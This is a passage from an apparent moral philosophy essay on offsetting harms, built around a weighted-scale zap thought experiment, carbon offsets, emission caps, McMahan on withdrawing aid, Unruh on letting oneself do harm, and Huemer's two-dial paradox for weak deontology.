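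It may also matter when A pays. *Who's Responsible for Offset Harms?* (Chappell 2020) discusses a puzzle from Caspar Hare in which Polluter pays her neighbour not to pour toxic waste into a river and then pours in her own. In a comment on the post, Hare points out that once she has paid, the farm downstream would be fine if she left, so her polluting ruins the farm. If she pollutes first and would not have paid otherwise, polluting does not make the outcome worse, and Hare thinks it is less obvious that she has done anything terrible. Chappell finds it odd that the order should matter so much and prefers to judge the two acts together. The table also combines A's acts. If we judged them separately and A paid D first, adding the weight would count as a harm of 1 lb, because D would already have brought the scale down to 6.

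### Must the same person do both?

Deigan's recipe for offsetting requires a harmful act and "an action by the same agent" that makes up for it. This is why A's net contribution in Prompted Removal is positive. If she could count D's removal as her own, her net contribution would be 1 − 1 = 0 lb.

The requirement is hard to defend as it stands. In Zap Offsetting, A has a red weight, wants a blue one, and may exchange them. Suppose instead that A only wants to get rid of a red weight and D only wants a blue one. B's machine lets anyone take a weight off whenever someone has put one on. They agree that A will put the red weight on and D will take a blue one off. C gets a 7 lb zap, and A and D each get what they want. If one person may do both, it is hard to see why two people may not do one each. But A's net contribution is now +1 lb and D's is −1 lb, so A has violated the constraint.

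Deigan could reply that the removal is partly A's doing, because she arranged it. This is plausible, but D's removal in Prompted Removal is also partly A's doing, since D acts only because A has added a weight. If A gets credit for every removal she brings about through someone else, she does nothing wrong in Prompted Removal, and if she gets credit for none, she can't offset by paying D.

We need to distinguish paying D from merely provoking her. John and colleagues require an offset to be a separate act by the same agent. In Paid Removal, A does two things: she adds the weight and pays D. In Prompted Removal, A only adds the weight, and D then acts out of conscience. So perhaps A must do something to get the weight lowered, though she needn't lower it herself. This fits the agreement about the red and blue weights, and is close enough to Deigan's view that he could probably accept it.

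A's net contribution also depends on which weight D removes. If D takes off the red weight that A has just put on, that weight does nothing to C. By Deigan's own standard for prevention, D has then prevented A's act from harming C, so A's net contribution is zero. If D takes off a blue weight instead, A's net contribution is +1 lb. It would be strange if the choice of weight mattered when someone else removes it but not when A does, since C feels the same zap either way.

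### The cost to D

So far D's help has been free. But removing a weight without adding one costs a large fee. Say it is $100.

In Prompted Removal, D pays $100 because A didn't feel like carrying a 1 lb weight. C is no worse off than if A had stayed away, but D is $100 poorer. D seems to have a reasonable complaint, even if C doesn't. A didn't make D do anything, but she left D to choose between paying and watching C suffer a worse zap, and D faced neither problem before A came.

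In Independent Removal, D would have paid the $100 anyway, so A hasn't cost her any more money. But she paid to bring C's zap down to 6 lb, and it stays at 7 lb. She can complain that A has wasted her gift, and C can complain that he has lost the benefit of it.

Chappell uses two tests of responsibility that help explain these complaints: whether someone's presence made the outcome worse, and whether she took on her share of the burden of preventing the harm. In his puzzle, Polluter and her neighbour have two barrels to deal with, and Chappell thinks each ought to reduce the dumping by one barrel. Polluter did so by paying, while the neighbour had to be paid. Chappell concludes that the neighbour is responsible for the ruined farm, although he dumped nothing.

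Many readers will find this hard to accept. A commenter on the post objects that Polluter could still have kept her barrel out of the river after the neighbour agreed. Chappell imagines Polluter answering the farmers, "You are no worse off because of me". He admits that this wouldn't convince a common-sense deontologist.

The tests still help to sort the cases involving D. In Independent Removal, A fails both, because C would have been better off without her and she has borne none of the burden. In Paid Removal, A passes both. In Prompted Removal, she passes the first but fails the second, because D has borne a burden that A should have borne.

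Chappell also describes a case in which the tests disagree in the opposite direction. Polluter would have dumped her barrel whether or not she could offset it, and if she hadn't paid the neighbour, a philanthropist would have. Without her, nobody would have dumped anything, so she has made the outcome worse. But she has paid the neighbour to keep one barrel out of the river, which the neighbour was unwilling to do for free. Chappell isn't sure what to think about this case.

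Prompted Removal seems easier to decide. If A gives D $100 afterwards, most of what was objectionable goes away, and the case becomes much like Paid Removal with a late payment. If D has nothing to pay in the first place, for example because she collects blue weights and B waives the fee for collectors, it is hard to find anyone A has wronged, provided A knew what D would do. This suggests that Prompted Removal is objectionable mainly because D pays rather than A.

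Berkey objects to a boater who takes advantage of his neighbour's bad intentions to go boating more cheaply. A similarly saves $100 by taking advantage of D's good intentions. Berkey's principle covers only wrongful intentions, but there seems to be equal reason to apply it to generous ones. We could then require A to spend at least what it would have cost her to remove a weight herself. This requirement is sensible when D has paid the fee, but it seems too strict when D is a collector, because A would have to spend $100 although nobody had lost anything.

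### Relying on D

A can't appeal to D's help if she had no reason to expect it. A commenter on Chappell's post imagines that after Polluter dumps her barrel, someone at the farm happens to test a drone that cleans the water, and the farm is saved. The commenter thinks Polluter is exactly as guilty as if the farm had been ruined. Chappell replies that she can't be guilty of ruining a farm that wasn't ruined, but agrees that the most important question is how she chose, given what she knew. Barry and Cullity's standard of reasonable evidence has the same result.

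In Uncertain Removal, A does have evidence about D, and given that evidence, the expected increase for C is 0.1 lb. A could try to cancel this by taking 0.1 lb off the scale. The scale would then end at 6.9 lb if D acts and 7.9 lb if D doesn't, so the expected weight would be 0.9 × 6.9 + 0.1 × 7.9 = 7 lb.

This is enough only if pain increases in proportion to weight. Suppose it increases with the square of the weight. Without A, the badness of C's zap is 7² = 49. With A's weight and her small removal, its expected badness is 0.9 × 6.9² + 0.1 × 7.9², or about 49.1. The difference is tiny here, but if an extra pound could turn a painful zap into a fatal one, it would be larger, and the chance that D does nothing would matter far more than the average weight.

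A could do better by waiting to see what D does and paying the $100 herself if D does nothing. C would then get 7 lb for certain, and A's expected cost would be 0.1 × $100 = $10. She would no longer be gambling with C's pain, although D would still have to pay nine times out of ten.

Cullity says that we treat other people as parametric when we treat what they do as a fixed part of our surroundings, and A would be treating D this way. If the scale had a spring that threw off any extra weight, A could rely on the spring as she relies on gravity. She can predict D's behaviour almost as well, but D, unlike a spring, can ask why she should have to bear a burden for A's convenience.

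Cullity also denies that people can reduce the harm they answer for by predicting that others will prevent it. He estimates the expected harm from one person's lifetime emissions. He assumes 540,000 climate deaths a year for 1,000 years, or 540 million in total. Someone in a high-emitting country produces about one two-billionth of the emissions, so that person's share is about 0.27 deaths.

Future generations may find a way to remove the gas from the atmosphere. If they did so after 100 years, this method would give only 0.027 of a death. Cullity doesn't think an emitter may use the lower figure. He says that someone who creates a threat can't defend doing so by pointing out that the people exposed to it may avert it.

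This is convincing when the victims would have to do the offsetting themselves. If C had to pay the $100 himself to get his zap back down to 7 lb, A could hardly say that she had done nothing to him. It is less convincing when A has paid D and has good evidence that D will act. The Standard Baseline doesn't distinguish between these cases, because it counts any response A can predict in her favor, including C's own. To reach the right verdict about C, we would have to count the $100 he spends as part of the harm.

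### When D has a duty to act

Suppose D is a guard whom C's family has hired to take off any weight that someone adds. D can't complain about having to do her job, but this doesn't seem to help A. Someone who pushes strangers into a swimming pool can't defend himself by saying that the lifeguard was on duty, even if the lifeguard never fails. The family hired D to protect C from people like A, not to make it acceptable for A to get rid of her weights.

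D's duty matters in a less obvious way if fulfilling it would have made C better off. Say the family has paid D to reduce the weight on the scale from 7 lb to 6. D is lazy and would have done nothing, but when she sees A add a weight, she feels ashamed and removes one. The scale ends at 7 lb, the same as if A had stayed away, but the family has paid for 6.

This is like Business Opportunity, except that D has the duty instead of A. The Moralized Baseline includes only duties that the agent herself carries out. A has no duty to remove a weight, so her baseline is still 7 lb, and she adds nothing to it.

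If we include other people's duties in the baseline, A may have to answer for weight that is D's fault. The baseline would be 6 lb, and A would have added 1 lb, which seems right. But if D stays lazy and does nothing even after A adds her weight, the scale ends at 8 lb. A would then have to answer for 8 − 6 = 2 lb, although she put only 1 lb on the scale.

We can avoid this by assuming that D does her duty in both situations we compare. If A adds a weight, the scale ends at 7 lb, and if she doesn't, it ends at 6. The difference is 1 lb whatever D actually does, which is also A's net contribution on Deigan's view. So his requirement that the same agent do the offsetting works best when D already owed C the removal. A then seems to be taking credit for something that belongs to C.

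If D fails to carry out a duty, A may want to blame her instead. Cullity considers an excuse of this kind for people who burned coal in London before the Clean Air Act of 1956. The smog of 1952 may have killed 12,000 people. A householder could have said that the complaint on the victims' behalf was against the legislators who had failed to regulate coal fires, and that he himself only had to support a change in the law. Cullity replies that our reasons to support such a law add to our reasons not to endanger people and don't replace them.

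He allows that other people's responsibility can reduce how much we have to give up to avoid a harm. But responsibility isn't a fixed quantity to be shared out. If you insist on speaking when a hostage-taker has threatened to hurt his hostage if you do, you have to answer for endangering the hostage, even though the hostage-taker is fully responsible for what he does. A is in a similar position if D neglects her duty. Even if D's neglect reduces how much A has to give up, A could avoid the problem by continuing to carry a 1 lb weight.

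### Two additions and one removal

Suppose another bystander, E, also adds 1 lb. D removes only one weight, so the scale ends at 7 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 8 lb. A and E might each say that D has offset their own weight.

A and E can't both be right to count D's removal, because each would then have a net contribution of zero even though C's zap is 1 lb worse. If we instead spread the removal over both additions, as Deigan does when one agent makes them both, A and E each have half a pound left to offset, which adds up to the pound that C suffers.

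We could also give all the credit to A, because she came first or because D is her friend. Or we could follow Deigan's requirement strictly and give neither of them any, so that A and E each contribute 1 lb and D contributes −1 lb. All of these methods give the correct total of 1 lb. So the need to avoid double counting shows only that no one may count the same removal twice, not that only the person who removes a weight can take credit for it.

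The total is a bigger problem for the counterfactual account. Suppose D removes one weight if anyone adds one, but never more than one. The scale would have held 7 lb if neither A nor E had acted, or if only one of them had. With both, it holds 8 lb. Given what the other did, each has made C's zap 1 lb worse. That adds up to 2 lb of harm, but the zap is only 1 lb worse than if neither had acted. The totals match if D was going to remove a weight anyway. The scale would then have held 6 lb with neither, 7 lb with one and 8 lb with both, so each adds 1 lb and together they add 2 lb.

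The fair division probably depends on why D acted. If A paid her, the removal is A's and E has offset nothing. If D acted out of concern for C, she wasn't doing A or E a favour, and it seems wrong for them to divide the removal between themselves, so the strict method looks best. If D said she was doing it for A's sake and paid the fee herself, I see no reason why E should get half.

Double counting also affects how far anyone may rely on D. Suppose ten people each add 1 lb, and each believes D has a 0.9 chance of removing a weight. If D will remove at most one, the expected weight is 7 + 10 − 0.9 = 16.1 lb, although each person calculated 7.1 lb. Their estimates of D may be accurate, but each of them left out the weights added by the other nine.

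### Wrongdoers who exchange their duties

Third parties can also take over duties to make up for past harm. For example, in a case that John and colleagues take from Victor Tadros, two wrongdoers each compensate the other's victim.

Suppose A has injured C, and E has injured F. A lives next door to F and could give her all the help she needs for $100, but helping C would cost A $200. E's costs are the other way round. If they each help their own victim, they spend $400 between them. If they exchange victims, they spend $200, and C and F get the same help.

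C can hardly object to getting help from E instead of A, unless he has some reason to want nothing to do with E. But suppose A helps F, and E then does nothing for C. A has spent $100 as she agreed, yet it seems clear that she still owes C something. C was not a party to the agreement, and A can't make E his only debtor without asking him. So the exchange may change who helps whom without relieving either wrongdoer of responsibility for making sure the help is given.

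Tadros (2015), in *Response to Blumenson*, thinks that committing a serious wrong gives someone a stringent duty to protect the victim, which can include protection from other people. In his example, one of four gang members assaults someone, realises that he was wrong, and then defends her against the other three at great cost to himself. Tadros thinks the state should not burden him further by punishing him, because he has already borne a great cost for his victim's sake.

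This is a kind of offsetting by preventing other people's harm. It counts towards what the attacker owes his victim afterwards, but it doesn't make the original assault permissible. Tadros also denies that a serious wrongdoer can always satisfy his duty by restoring the victim to the position she would have been in without the wrong. If restoring her is only a small burden to him, he may have to do more. So even if D pays A's debt to C out of kindness, A may still owe more.

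Such duties can be redirected only within limits. Tadros points out that if you have promised to deliver a television to someone's house, you must bear the cost of driving there, but the recipient may not make you drive the same distance for some other purpose. Similarly, A's duty to spend $200 on C doesn't entitle anyone to make her spend it on F. The exchange works because C gets his help from E in return.

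The same kind of exchange raises a problem for Deigan if it happens before anyone has been hurt. Suppose C and F are attached to separate machines, each with 7 lb on its scale. A adds 1 lb to C's scale, and E adds 1 lb to F's. As A and E agreed beforehand, A then removes 1 lb from F's scale and E removes 1 lb from C's. Both scales end at 7 lb, and neither C nor F is worse off than if A and E had done nothing.

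A's net contribution to C's pain is +1 lb, and her net contribution to F's is −1 lb. These are separate harms, so A violates Deigan's constraint, and so does E. Deigan is surely right about someone who hurts C and makes up for it by helping F. But here somebody has removed a weight for each victim. If A and E may exchange their duties after an injury, it seems at least as reasonable to let them exchange them to prevent one.

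### Caps and double counting

A legal limit on emissions can work like Prompted Removal. Suppose a law caps emissions at 100 tonnes a year and the government issues 100 permits, all of which people would use. If A buys a permit and emits a tonne, someone else has to emit a tonne less. The total is 100 tonnes whatever she does, so she adds nothing by the Standard Baseline.

A has paid for the permit, which makes her position better than if she had left the problem to D. But the money goes to whoever sold the permit, and the person who has to cut back may be someone who could no longer afford one. If A wanted a holiday and that person needed to heat her house, that person might have a complaint about how the burden was distributed, even though nobody faces more danger from the climate.

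A cap can also defeat an attempt to offset. Suppose A emits a tonne somewhere the cap doesn't apply and pays a factory under the cap to emit a tonne less. The factory now has a spare permit. If it sells the permit, the buyer emits the tonne that A paid the factory not to emit, so total emissions still rise by A's tonne. To offset her tonne, A has to make sure nobody uses the permit.

Governments face the problem of A, E and the single removal when they trade emission reductions. Article 6 of the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty, requires them to avoid double counting when one country uses another's reductions to meet its own target. Under guidance they adopted in Glasgow in 2021, they do this with "corresponding adjustments", in which the seller adds the reduction back to its emissions total and the buyer subtracts it from its own.

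Suppose one country cuts its emissions from 100 million tonnes to 90 and sells the reduction to another, which emits 60. If both counted the reduction, they would report 90 and 50, a total of 140 million tonnes, although they emitted 150. With the adjustment, the seller reports 100 and the buyer 50. The buyer gets credit for a reduction someone else made, as A does when she pays D, but the seller can no longer count it.

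The adjustment keeps the national accounts accurate, but it doesn't necessarily cover a private passenger who pays for trees abroad. The country where the trees grow may count the gas they absorb towards its own target. If it would have met that target exactly without the trees, it can now let a power station emit an extra tonne for every tonne they absorb. If it does, those emissions cancel out the removal the passenger paid for.

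## Withdrawing, blocking or failing to make an offset

An offset protects someone only while it stays in place. Suppose B's machine has 7 lb of weights on its scale, but a balloon lifts 1 lb, so C is about to get a 6 lb zap. A wants the balloon for a party and unties it, so C gets a 7 lb zap instead. Untying the balloon has the same effect on C as adding a 1 lb weight. If D tied the balloon there, it seems clear that A has hurt C. If A tied it there herself, then arguably she has only stopped helping him, and she had no duty to help him in the first place.

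### McMahan's tests

In *Killing, Letting Die, and Withdrawing Aid*, McMahan (1993) tries to say when removing a protection does harm and when it merely allows harm. In one of his cases, someone jumps from a burning building, and a firefighter puts a self-standing net underneath and runs off to other work. The jumper's enemy pulls the net away, and the jumper dies. In another, you have given your accountant full power over your money. Because of a misunderstanding, he is about to sign away 10% of your income to save people in a poor village, and you phone to tell him not to. Both you and the enemy stop help that was on its way, but the enemy seems to kill the jumper, while you seem only to let the villagers die.

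As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, McMahan holds that someone who removes a protection merely allows harm if he provided it himself and it either needs more from him or isn't working yet. Otherwise he does harm. The enemy does harm when he removes the net because he didn't provide it. You merely allow harm when you withhold the money, since it is yours and hasn't reached anyone. One person can also act for another, so if D asks A to untie D's balloon, A counts as its provider.

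Applying these tests to a balloon takes some interpretation. Persson and Savulescu (2005), in *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid*, report that for McMahan, aid needs more from its provider if it keeps using something that belongs to him, even if he has nothing left to do. So a balloon that A still owns needs more from her, because she can't use it elsewhere. It is also unclear when the balloon starts working. McMahan thinks a firefighter who moves his own net to save five other people merely lets the jumper die, presumably because the net hasn't caught anyone yet. By the same reasoning, a balloon isn't working until the machine fires.

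| Who tied the balloon on | Who owns it now | When A unties it | Verdict on McMahan's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | Before or during the zap | A allows the extra pain |
| A | C, as a gift from A | Before the zap | A allows the extra pain |
| A | C, as a gift from A | During the zap | A does harm |
| D | D | Before or during the zap | A does harm, unless D asked her to untie it |

The verdict on taking back the gift before the machine fires looks wrong. A has taken something that belongs to C and made him suffer more, and the timing shouldn't matter. Woollard's account does better, because she counts removing a barrier as doing harm if the barrier belongs to the victim. McMahan could reply that the balloon is already working once it lowers the weight on the scale. But then the net also seems to be working once it is under the jumper, so the firefighter who moves it would be killing him.

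### Simpler accounts of removing a protection

Samuel Rickless follows Foot in treating every removal of a barrier as allowing harm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks we misjudge the net case because the enemy acts from malice, and that a passer-by who moved the net to save five people would merely let the jumper die. But A bears C no malice when she takes D's balloon for her party, and she still seems to harm C. Rickless makes an exception for a hangman who opens the trapdoor under an innocent man, because the man faced no threat until the hangman started a new sequence of events. That exception doesn't cover the balloon case, since B's machine was going to fire anyway.

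Persson and Savulescu also disagree with McMahan, but in the opposite direction. They hold that you let something happen only if it would have happened even if you had made no decision. A therefore causes C's extra pain when she unties her balloon from the scale, whoever tied it there, because the balloon would have stayed if she had fainted. If she had been holding the string instead, letting go would only allow the pain to increase, because fainting would also have released the balloon.

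They suspect that McMahan calls some withdrawals "letting die" because he already thinks they are permissible. On his view, a man who removes fish from his aquarium merely lets them die if he bred them. If a fish from the sea has slipped in among them, he kills that one and lets the others die.

This example makes McMahan's use of "kill" look strange, but it is less damaging to the moral point. If A unties two balloons, one hers and one D's, it isn't absurd to think that C can complain about one of the pounds but not the other. Persson and Savulescu don't think much depends on whether the act is called killing. They reject the view that killing is harder to justify than letting die, and they find it absurd to say that one may never withdraw aid one was free not to give.

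Deigan's way of counting gives similar results without labelling the act. If A ties a balloon on and later takes it off, her net contribution is −1 + 1 = 0 lb. If she takes off D's balloon, her net contribution is +1 lb.

But his count leaves out whether C was relying on the balloon. Suppose D offered to remove a weight, and C declined because A's balloon was already there. A unties it after D has gone home. C gets 7 lb, although he would have got 6 lb if A had never helped him, and A's net contribution is still zero. *Are Enabling and Allowing Harm Morally Equivalent?* (2015) argues that people's reasonable reliance on protections helps to show that removing one is harder to justify than failing to prevent harm. This seems right about C, though A could have avoided the problem by warning him while D was still there.

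### Withdrawing the offset for one's own increase

A has less freedom to untie the balloon if she tied it on to offset a weight she had added herself. The scale then holds 7 + 1 − 1 = 7 lb. If she unties the balloon, C gets 8 lb, and she can't say that she has only taken back a gift.

McMahan's paper deals with this through a condition that the person who withdraws aid must not be causally responsible for the victim's need for it. A is responsible for one pound of what C needs protection from. But Persson and Savulescu point out that McMahan doesn't treat this condition as necessary elsewhere. For example, suppose you infect someone with a deadly disease, keep him alive by connecting him to your body, and then disconnect yourself. McMahan thinks that disconnecting yourself only lets him die, but may make it true that you killed him when you infected him. Similarly, even if untying the balloon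 only allows the extra pain, it leaves A with an increase she hasn't offset.

The same could happen with trees. If Nikita's flight emits 6.2 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and she grows trees that absorb 6.2 tonnes and then burns them, her net contribution is 6.2 − 6.2 + 6.2 = 6.2 tonnes. If a neighbour who has never flown grows the same trees for firewood and burns them, his net contribution is −6.2 + 6.2 = 0. Both burn the same amount of wood, but Nikita also undoes the offset for her flight.

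### Stopping someone else from offsetting

Now suppose A has added a weight, so the scale holds 8 lb, and D is about to take one off. Another bystander, E, holds D's arm until the machine fires. C gets 8 lb instead of 7, although E never touched the scale.

It is unclear whether Deigan's constraint forbids this. If stopping someone from adding a weight counts as a decrease, then stopping someone from removing one should count as an increase, and E contributes 1 lb. But Deigan doubts that preventing other people's emissions can offset one's own. If he is right, it is hard to see why E's interference should count as an increase, and the constraint wouldn't apply to E. That would be awkward, because what E does seems almost as bad as adding a weight.

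Matthew Hanser thinks that preventing people from being saved is a third category, separate from killing and letting die. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he considers it morally equivalent to allowing harm if other things are equal, but worse if the resources the victim needs don't belong to the agent. E has no right to D's arm or to the fee D is willing to pay, so holding her back is worse than failing to help C. If D needed E's ladder to reach the scale, and E took it home, E would be more like someone who doesn't help. Barry and Øverland also use a third category, enabling harm, but they place it between doing and allowing harm. They think people must make greater sacrifices to avoid enabling harm than to avoid allowing it, and greater sacrifices still to avoid doing it.

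E could also have stopped D before she set out by telling her, truthfully, that the fee is $100 and that a malaria charity would do more good with the money. Suppose D agrees and stays at home. C gets 8 lb, as he did when E held D's arm, but E doesn't seem to have harmed him. Stefánsson's argument for donating instead of offsetting could likewise dissuade a reader who was about to pay for trees, but nobody would accuse Stefánsson of causing floods.

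The difference between these cases seems to depend mostly on whether D makes up her own mind, not on whether her rescue was already under way. E could give D the same honest advice when her hand is already on the weight, and she would still decide whether to lift it. But lying to her a day earlier that the machine is broken seems about as bad as holding her arm. This fits Woollard's remark about harms that come about wholly through another person's independent will.

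How far the rescue has progressed can still matter indirectly. D's help is usually less certain before she sets out. If she has a 0.9 chance of removing a weight, as in Uncertain Removal, and E's lie lowers it to 0.4, the expected weight rises from 7.1 lb to 0.4 × 7 + 0.6 × 8 = 7.6 lb. E therefore adds half a pound in expectation, compared with a whole pound if D was certain to act. C is also more likely to be relying on a rescue that has begun, but he may rely on a promise too. *Are Enabling and Allowing Harm Morally Equivalent?* includes people who reasonably believe that someone will put a protection in place.

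### Letting oneself do harm

Say nobody has offset A's weight, and the machine won't fire for another hour. A could still take a weight off, but she walks away. Unlike a bystander who also leaves the scale alone, she will have made C's zap worse if she does nothing.

Jason Hanna (not the Hanna who wrote *Harm*) raises a puzzle about such cases in *Doing, Allowing, and the Moral Relevance of the Past* (2015). An agent saves five people instead of a sixth, who is in danger because of something the agent did earlier. By letting the sixth person die, the agent makes it true that he has killed that person. Hanna argues that deontologists' most promising replies are hard to defend.

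Unruh's *Letting Climate Change* discusses this problem as one of letting oneself do harm. Her main case, Poisoner, is adapted from Hanna's: "Earlier this morning, Agent deposited a dose of lethal poison into a teapot". Victim drinks from this pot every afternoon. "Unless Agent warns Victim now, Victim will drink the tea and die".

Unruh describes two intuitions about variants of this case, using Ingmar Persson's names for them. The first is the self-other divide. If Agent can either warn Victim or save two strangers from drowning, but not both, it seems that she should warn Victim, because she created the danger to him. The second is the present-self focus, on which what Agent does now matters more than what she did this morning. If two people are going to drink the tea, and Agent can reach them in time only by running over a stranger trapped on the road, it seems wrong for her to run him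 over, even though she would then have killed one person instead of two.

The intuitions conflict if we must treat letting oneself kill as equivalent to either killing or letting die. If it were equivalent to letting die, Agent would be choosing between letting one person die and letting two die, so she should save the two swimmers. If it were equivalent to killing, she would be choosing between killing two people and killing one, so she should run over the stranger.

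Deigan's constraint has trouble with the second kind of choice. Suppose A has added 1 lb to C's scale and 1 lb to F's, and can remove both only by adding 1 lb to a third person's. If she does nothing, she makes a positive net contribution to two harms, and if she acts, she makes one to a third harm. She violates the constraint either way, and it doesn't determine which violation she should choose. Most people who are drawn to the present-self focus would presumably tell her not to add the weight to the third person's scale.

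### Undoing one's own rescue

Hanna makes the problem harder with a case called Two Buttons. Last week, Agent started something that is about to kill five people. Five minutes ago, she pressed a button that will save them but kill someone else. She can now press a second button, which would undo the effects of the first, so the one would live and the five would die. Pressing the first button is like offsetting the danger to the five by harming someone else, and pressing the second would withdraw that offset.

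According to Unruh, Hanna thinks deontologists would presumably require Agent to press the second button, because it would be odd to forbid her to start a deadly reaction but permit her to let it continue when she could easily stop it. Unruh replies that the five are now safe, so one could also say that Agent may not put them in danger again. The distinction between doing and allowing doesn't help Agent decide, because she lets herself do harm whether she presses the button or not.

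Unruh doesn't think the number of lives saved settles whether Agent should press the second button either. If people must reverse their wrong acts, Agent should press it even though this saves fewer people. If people may not recreate a threat, Agent should not press it even if pressing it would save more.

Hanna suggests that our intuitions depend on how recent the harmful act was, so that Agent should stop the threat she started five minutes ago before the one she started last week. Unruh thinks they depend on the order of the acts instead. Suppose that Agent has done nothing yet, but knows that she will endanger the five and then press the first button. She can disable that button now. If our intuitions depended on nearness in time, she should care more about the threat to the five, which she will start sooner, and so should leave the button working. But disabling it still seems permissible.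 Unruh concludes that we find it more objectionable to start a new threat than to leave an old one running.

This describes the intuitions better, but it doesn't justify them. If Hanna is right that Agent must undo her latest act, then Agent may have to withdraw an offset that endangers someone new, even after it has made her earlier victims safe. That is hard to accept without a reason to think the order of her acts matters so much.

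### What Agent owes to Victim

One way to reconcile the two intuitions is to treat the poisoning and the failure to warn as one long act of killing. Defenders would then have to explain why running over the stranger is worse. They could say that we have more control over what we do now than over what we have already done, but Unruh points out that this doesn't help with Two Buttons, where Agent has already started both threats. Another way is to invent a category between doing and allowing, which Unruh calls "dallowing". She thinks this raises more questions than it answers, such as how much harder dallowing is to justify than allowing.

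Unruh prefers to treat letting oneself do harm as an unusual kind of allowing. She appeals to special obligations to explain why it is harder to justify than ordinary allowing. Agent wronged Victim by putting poison in the pot, because this imposed a risk of death on him, so she now owes it to him to prevent that death. This obligation is stronger than her reason to save the swimmers but weaker than her reason not to run over the stranger, which fits both intuitions.

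Hanna rejects this explanation because it doesn't seem to cover future harm. He imagines someone with a condition that will make her violent while sleepwalking. The cure is expensive, and the same money would prevent much more harm if she gave it away. It seems she should still buy the cure, although she hasn't wronged anyone yet. Unruh replies that we also have special obligations to people we can foresee wronging. Similarly, someone who tends to drive home drunk should book a taxi in advance, even if the fare would save a life elsewhere. Unruh adds that even if we owe nothing directly to people we haven't wronged yet, we may have an indirect obligation not to end up wronging them.

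Suppose Agent serves tea with arsenic in it because someone else labelled the jar as sugar. Unruh thinks that once Agent finds out, she should go back to help the people drinking her tea before she helps strangers, even though she poisoned them innocently.

Persson raises the more basic worry that all this is "repulsive moral self-indulgence". Bruns makes a similar complaint about agent-based constraints. Unruh's answer is at least better than appealing to Agent's clean record, because Agent owes the obligation to Victim.

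An example from Persson and Savulescu supports this. A machine gives a dying patient a drug that is his only chance of living longer, but he turns out to be allergic to it. If you leave the machine on, he will die from the allergy, and you will have killed him by giving him the drug. If you switch it off, his disease will kill him at the moment the allergy would have. They argue that if leaving it on would be even slightly better for him, you should leave it on, so killing can't be harder to justify than letting die. Someone worried about her own record would switch the machine off, but someone who thinks about what she owes the patient has no reason to choose the option that is worse for him. Unruh can therefore agree with their verdict without giving up the self-other divide.

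The obligation may be weaker than Unruh's intuitions suggest. In Potential Poisoner, Agent doesn't know whether she put arsenic or sugar in the tea. She can either go back and pour it away or save five strangers who she knows have swallowed arsenic. Unruh thinks she may leave the five to die even if she is only 75% certain that the tea is poisoned. If one person is going to drink it, Agent would be preventing 0.75 expected deaths instead of five certain ones. Many people will doubt that this is permissible.

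### Past emissions

Unruh applies her account to climate change. Past emissions will cause a rise in infectious diseases unless we act now, much as the tea will kill Victim unless Agent warns him. If the people who could act now are the same agent as the people who emitted, they let themselves do harm by failing to act.

This requires an agent that can do or allow harm and that persists over time. Unruh thinks a government may qualify. A government that funds coal-fired power stations today and fails to act on climate change in 50 years is in an important sense the same government, even though all its members will have changed. She compares it to a city council that bought faulty railway switches years ago and now doesn't replace them. A pressure group that had no part in buying the switches merely allows harm if it could get the council to replace them but doesn't. So on her view, a developed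 country can't meet its obligations just by keeping its current emissions low.

Unruh says that an individual presumably can't make a perceptible difference to total emissions. But a perceptible difference may not be necessary, and a person persists over time much more clearly than a government does. Someone who has emitted 14 tonnes a year for 40 years has emitted 560 tonnes, which amounts to about 0.13 expected deaths at 2.26 × 10⁻⁴ deaths per tonne. Capturing the same amount now at $15 a tonne would cost $8,400 and reduce the risk from then on, but it couldn't undo any harm the gas had already done.

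By Stefánsson's figures, she could save at least one life by giving the same money to a malaria charity. So she faces a choice like Agent's, between people she has endangered and strangers she could help more. But the choice in Poisoner is between one certain death and two, while hers is between less than 0.13 of a death and at least one. Even if she owes something extra to the people her emissions put at risk, that doesn't obviously make up for such a large difference.

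### The person who caused the increase and the bystander

The comparison is easier if the agent who caused the increase cannot do more good elsewhere. Suppose A and D are standing by the machine an hour before it fires. A has added 1 lb, D has done nothing, and either could pay $100 to remove a weight.

It seems clear that A should pay. When she first arrived, the fee was high enough that she could permissibly walk past, and D may still walk past for the same reason. But the fee doesn't excuse A's leaving C with a worse zap than he would have got without her. She owes it to him to pay for the removal, and D doesn't, even though the fee would be the same for both. Deigan's constraint would also require A to pay.

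A's extra duty covers only the pound she added. Once she has removed a pound, the scale holds 7 lb again, and she has no more reason than D to remove the rest. A can remove any of the weights, or if D is willing to remove one for $50, A can pay D to do it.

The duty is probably weaker if A isn't at fault, for example if someone bumped into her and her weight fell onto the scale. It may then be too much to ask her to bear even a small cost to remove it. But if A or D has to pay the $100, it still seems fairer for A to pay. If she refuses, or can't afford it, D has the same reason to help C as before, since C's pain will be just as bad whoever put the weight there.

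## Judging the acts of several agents together

When A swaps weights on B's machine, a defender of the constraint against doing harm can excuse her by judging her two acts together, since the whole swap leaves C as he was. Huemer (2009), in *A Paradox for Weak Deontology*, describes a case that makes it hard to avoid judging acts together. Each of two acts seems to break the constraint, but doing both makes everyone better off. The case is harder if two different people do the two acts.

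### Two dials

Huemer attacks a modest principle, Weak Deontology, which holds that at least one way of harming people is wrong even if it produces a greater but comparable benefit for others. The principle doesn't specify which way, and it leaves open whether a vastly greater benefit could justify such a harm. Anyone who would turn a trolley from five people onto one, but wouldn't kill a healthy patient to give his organs to five others, can accept it.

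In Torture Transfer, Mary works at a prison and finds two prisoners, Alan and Bill, strapped to machines that run an electric current through them. Neither deserves this, and Mary can't stop it completely, but she can reach two dials. Turning up the first increases Alan's current and reduces Bill's by twice as much. Turning up the second increases Bill's current and reduces Alan's by twice as much. Mary turns up the first dial and then immediately turns up the second. Suppose both prisoners start at pain level 3 and each turn raises one prisoner's pain by one level.

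| What Mary does | Alan's pain | Bill's pain | Who is worse off because of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns the first dial | 3 + 1 = 4 | 3 − 2 = 1 | Alan |
| Then turns the second dial | 4 − 2 = 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 | Bill |
| Both turns together | 3 + 1 − 2 = 2 | 3 − 2 + 1 = 2 | Nobody |

Huemer uses the case to argue against Weak Deontology as follows.

1. If it is wrong to do one act, and wrong to do a second given that one does the first, then it is wrong to do both.
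2. If Weak Deontology is true, it is wrong to turn the first dial.
3. If Weak Deontology is true, it is wrong to turn the second dial given that one turns the first.
4. So if Weak Deontology is true, it is wrong to turn both dials.
5. But it isn't wrong to turn both dials.
6. So Weak Deontology is false.

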